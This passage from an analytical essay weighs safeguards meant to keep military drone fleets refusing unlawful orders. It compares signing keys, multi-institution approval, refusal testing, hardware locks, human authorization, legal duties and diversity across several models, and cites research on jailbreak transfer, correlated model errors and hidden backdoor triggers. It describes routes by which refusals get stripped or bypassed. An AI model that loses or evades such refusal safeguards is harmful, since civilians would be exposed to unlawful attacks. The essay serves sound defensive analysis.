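Five institutions could share the power to sign updates, such as the supplier, the military command, an independent inspector, a court and a legislative committee. If an update needs signatures from any three of them, one stolen key isn't enough to approve it. If the rule also covers standing instructions, it blocks attempts to insert jailbreaks there.

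*Law-Following AI* discusses a similar problem with courts. If government AI agents followed the latest judicial reading of the law, a single trial judge could change the behavior of all of them. The article suggests that randomly chosen panels of judges should hear such disputes first, as three-judge panels already do in some US election cases. There seems to be no public record of an armed fleet whose updates need approval from separate institutions, so the case for shared approval rests mostly on analogies like this.

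Shared approval is slow, and people would be under the most pressure to bypass it in an emergency. If a military let urgent updates skip shared approval, the technician could use that route to remove the check. CrowdStrike's faulty file went out through a similar channel for urgent updates.

### Testing refusals during a staged release

In a staged release, the update office sends a new version to a few drones first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that are obvious in normal use, but a loss of refusals isn't. Testers would therefore have to give the first drones simulated unlawful orders, along with similar lawful ones, before and after the update. That should catch most accidental losses and crude tampering, whether from a weight edit or retraining.

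A perfect test score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that obeyed one unlawful order in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot show that life-critical software is as reliable as it needs to be. Such testing is even less useful for detecting a hidden trigger.

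The tests also need to be mandatory. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. The US advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to come with a standard document listing their known failures. Without such a rule, a commander who finds the tests inconvenient can skip them. Releasing a change in stages still carries some risk, because ten altered drones in the first stage are enough to attack a crowd.

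### Locks outside the model

A coded lock outside the model works against all three routes. For example, each drone could have a separate chip that software updates can't change and that disables the weapon over the country's own cities. The president's order would then fail unless someone opened every drone to get around the lock. But the lock would also prevent the drones from defending those cities against an invasion.

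Classifiers are more flexible, but using several together may add less protection than expected. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied combinations of jailbreak defenses around one model and found that the defenses tended to fail on the same requests. Differences in how hard it was to get each harmful behavior from the undefended model explained 71% of this association. The study did not test coded locks, which might fail for different reasons because they don't interpret language.

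### A person who approves each attack

Human authorization also works against all three routes, as long as the person really makes the decision. ARI describes two accidents with American Patriot missile batteries during the Iraq war. In the first, a battery shot down an allied Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to react. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. In the second, an officer ordered launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

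ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It cites research that people can barely make sense of a situation in under three seconds and do better with more time, up to about seven seconds. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule would not apply to defenses that have to react immediately.

Having five seconds to review each attack may help an operator catch a machine's mistake, but it does little to stop an operator who wants to obey. One loyal person could approve 720 attacks in an hour. To replace the check that a thousand soldiers provide, a force would need many operators, each responsible for a few drones, which would lose much of the staff savings that make a fleet attractive. The force would also need working radio links. ARI considers jammed communications the strongest military argument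 for autonomy, because a drone that must wait for approval is useless when it can't receive any.

### Putting the duty into law

Lawfare points out that nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent, so the fear of prosecution that restrains soldiers has to deter the people around the machine instead. *Law-Following AI* considers legal duties for anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses such agents. One possible rule would make it illegal, with some exceptions, to knowingly possess an agent that does not follow the law. Under that rule, the technician would break the law by altering the model, before any drone fired, and might refuse for that reason.

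Immunity rules make later lawsuits a weak deterrent against governments, so the article also proposes that agents pass a test of whether they follow the law before they do high-stakes government work. Congress could require the government to run its agents only on chips that block uncertified ones. The article acknowledges that such requirements could slow the government's adoption of AI, and calls this perhaps the most significant objection.

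Legal duties are weakest against a president, who may be able to promise pardons and has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. The article leaves open whether an agent could lawfully reject the president's interpretation. An agent might instead predict how a court would rule, but many limits on the executive never come before a court. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legal concepts such as criminal intent are hard to apply to machines.

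### Would three models be safer than one?

Geer and colleagues recommended using a mix of computers, and a fleet's operator can do the equivalent by buying several models. This helps most if the models fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested for ordinary software in 1986.

In one experiment, 27 students at two universities separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of these programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Students at different universities had made the same mistakes, often in the harder geometry.

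In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. They found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, and many of the programs made the same geometric error. Diversity still helped when three programs voted, reducing the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131 and the worst case from 10,469 to 419.

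Different language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some of this agreement may be only because one wrong answer was more tempting than the others. But more accurate models had more closely matching errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A military that bought the three best models might therefore get less diversity than it expected.

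Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

These studies measured mistakes, not refusals. The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 small base models, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and measured how often each of the resulting 150 models complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

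| What two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts that work on them | Chance that a reliable jailbreak for one is also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither the data nor the training run | 0.779 | 59% |

Here, a reliable jailbreak is a prompt that works at least 90% of the time. Most of the difference between models came from repeating the training, and changing the data added little. A supplier might therefore be able to diversify a fleet by training the same model several times, although each training run is expensive for a large model. But models that shared only their design and safety training still had most of their weaknesses in common. These models all had 1 billion weights, so larger models from rival companies may differ more.

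Suppose a military puts three models in its thousand drones, each in a third of the fleet. A weight edit for one model won't work on the others, but the technician can make three edits with little more work than one takes. The split helps only if a different office controls each model's updates. One dishonest office could then remove refusal from about 333 drones, which is too few to hold a capital but more than enough to attack a crowd.

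Splitting the fleet among three models offers some protection from a jailbreak attacker who gets only one try. If a reliable jailbreak for one model has an independent 59% chance of working on each of the other two, it works on all three about 35% of the time (0.59²). An attacker with private copies of the models can keep searching for a jailbreak that works on all three, or send each group of drones its own. Vals AI's targeting tests suggest that mixing suppliers would help with some failures, such as marking the Minab school as a target, but not with others, such as complying when told that the task is a game.

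Alternatively, every drone could carry all three models and fire only if they all agreed, so that any model with its refusals intact could prevent the shot. If each model had an independent 5% chance of losing its refusals, the chance of all three losing them would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if there were also a 1% chance that one person could have all three altered, the total would be slightly over 1%, about 80 times as high. Keeping the models under separate control therefore matters much more than adding models. Requiring agreement also triples the computing and adds false refusals. If each model wrongly refused 1% of lawful orders, the drone could refuse up to 3%.

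### What if the owner holds every key?

Most of these measures stop outsiders and insiders acting alone. A president who controls the update office and appoints everyone who approves its work can have those officials sign weights with refusal removed, skip the tests and waive human authorization. Secure signing even helps such a president, because it prevents anyone else from restoring the refusals.

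The usual proposal is to divide the keys and add outside inspection, so that a silent change would need many people, but how much this protects depends on who those people are. Suppose three of five keyholders must sign, and each independently refuses 20% of the time, like the soldiers in the illustrative army. The president then gets the signatures 94% of the time. If each refuses 80% of the time, the president gets them only 6% of the time. Because there are only five keyholders, compared with a thousand soldiers, each has to be much more likely to refuse. They must also be hard to replace, because a keyholder whom the president can dismiss as quickly as China's leaders dismissed General Xu adds little protection.

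The reply is more convincing about the hardware. A government that owns the drones could eventually replace their protected chips, or force the manufacturer to help. But if each drone took two hours, 50 technicians would need a 40-hour week to change a thousand of them. Any of the technicians could refuse or warn a journalist, so the president would again depend on many people's cooperation.

Inspection can also warn that a model has been changed. *KNOX* (2026) describes hardware-backed records that let an outside verifier check offline, among other things, whether the weights that ran match the approved model. Inspectors from the legislature could collect these records from every drone, and a drone that stopped providing them would also arouse suspicion. Inspectors without access to the hardware might still learn something from a model's behavior. Chang and colleagues used only 50 jailbreak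 prompts to identify which of 75 training runs a model came from, with 98% accuracy, but they did not test whether this method would reveal a later fine-tune.

A warning doesn't stop the drones and may come too late. A stricter design would arm the drones only if inspectors had recently approved them, but that would give the inspectors a veto over the country's defense and would fail whenever an enemy jammed the signal.

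Divided control can protect against a leader who inherits it and has little time to undo it. It protects much less against a leader who has years to replace the keyholders, and not at all against a government that never adopts it. ARI argues that safeguards are also harder to add once weapons are in service, because the programs have gained supporters and the armed forces depend on them.

### A fleet that is hard to alter is hard to correct

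The barriers that stop a harmful update also delay repairs. If drones mistake schools for barracks, or a new jailbreak starts to spread, every extra signature required for a fix prolongs the harm. Locking the weights in hardware also preserves undiscovered mistakes and any secret loyalty that a supplier has hidden in the model.

One compromise is to make it easier to restrict the fleet than to loosen its restrictions. New weights might need three signatures, while any one keyholder could ground the drones. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that works on this principle. It runs two separate programs and turns the signals red if they disagree. Unlike stopping trains, which is usually safe, grounding a fleet during an invasion is dangerous, and someone planning a coup might want to ground the units that would have defended the government.

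Returning to an earlier approved version is less drastic, and perhaps one keyholder could be allowed to order it. But the old version may have a weakness that attackers already know about, and its signature would still be valid, so the drones would need an up-to-date list of acceptable versions. Whoever maintained that list would become another controller.

| Remedy | Against a weight edit or retraining | Against a jailbreak | Against an intruder or lone insider | Against the supplier | Against a military command or political leader |
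|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights and hardware checks | Strong | Only in signed standing instructions | Strong, unless they get the key | Only if someone else holds the key | None if they hold the key |
| Approval by several institutions | Strong | Only in standing instructions | Strong | Good, unless the change is hidden | Depends on whether they can replace the keyholders |
| Staged release with refusal tests | Good, except for hidden triggers | Only for jailbreaks that testers try | Good | Good, except for hidden triggers | None if they can skip the tests |
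| Coded lock outside the model | Strong for the cases it covers | Strong for the cases it covers | Strong, unless they can reach the lock | Strong if someone else builds the lock | Delays them until they replace the lock |
| Human authorization of each attack | Good if the person really decides | Good if the person really decides | Good | Good | Depends on how many operators would refuse |
| Legal duties | Deters people from making the change | Deters people from using one | Deters insiders, but hardly foreign intruders | Good | Weak if they can pardon or reinterpret |
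| Several different models | Good only with separate update offices | Partial | Partial | Good against any one supplier | None if they control every model |
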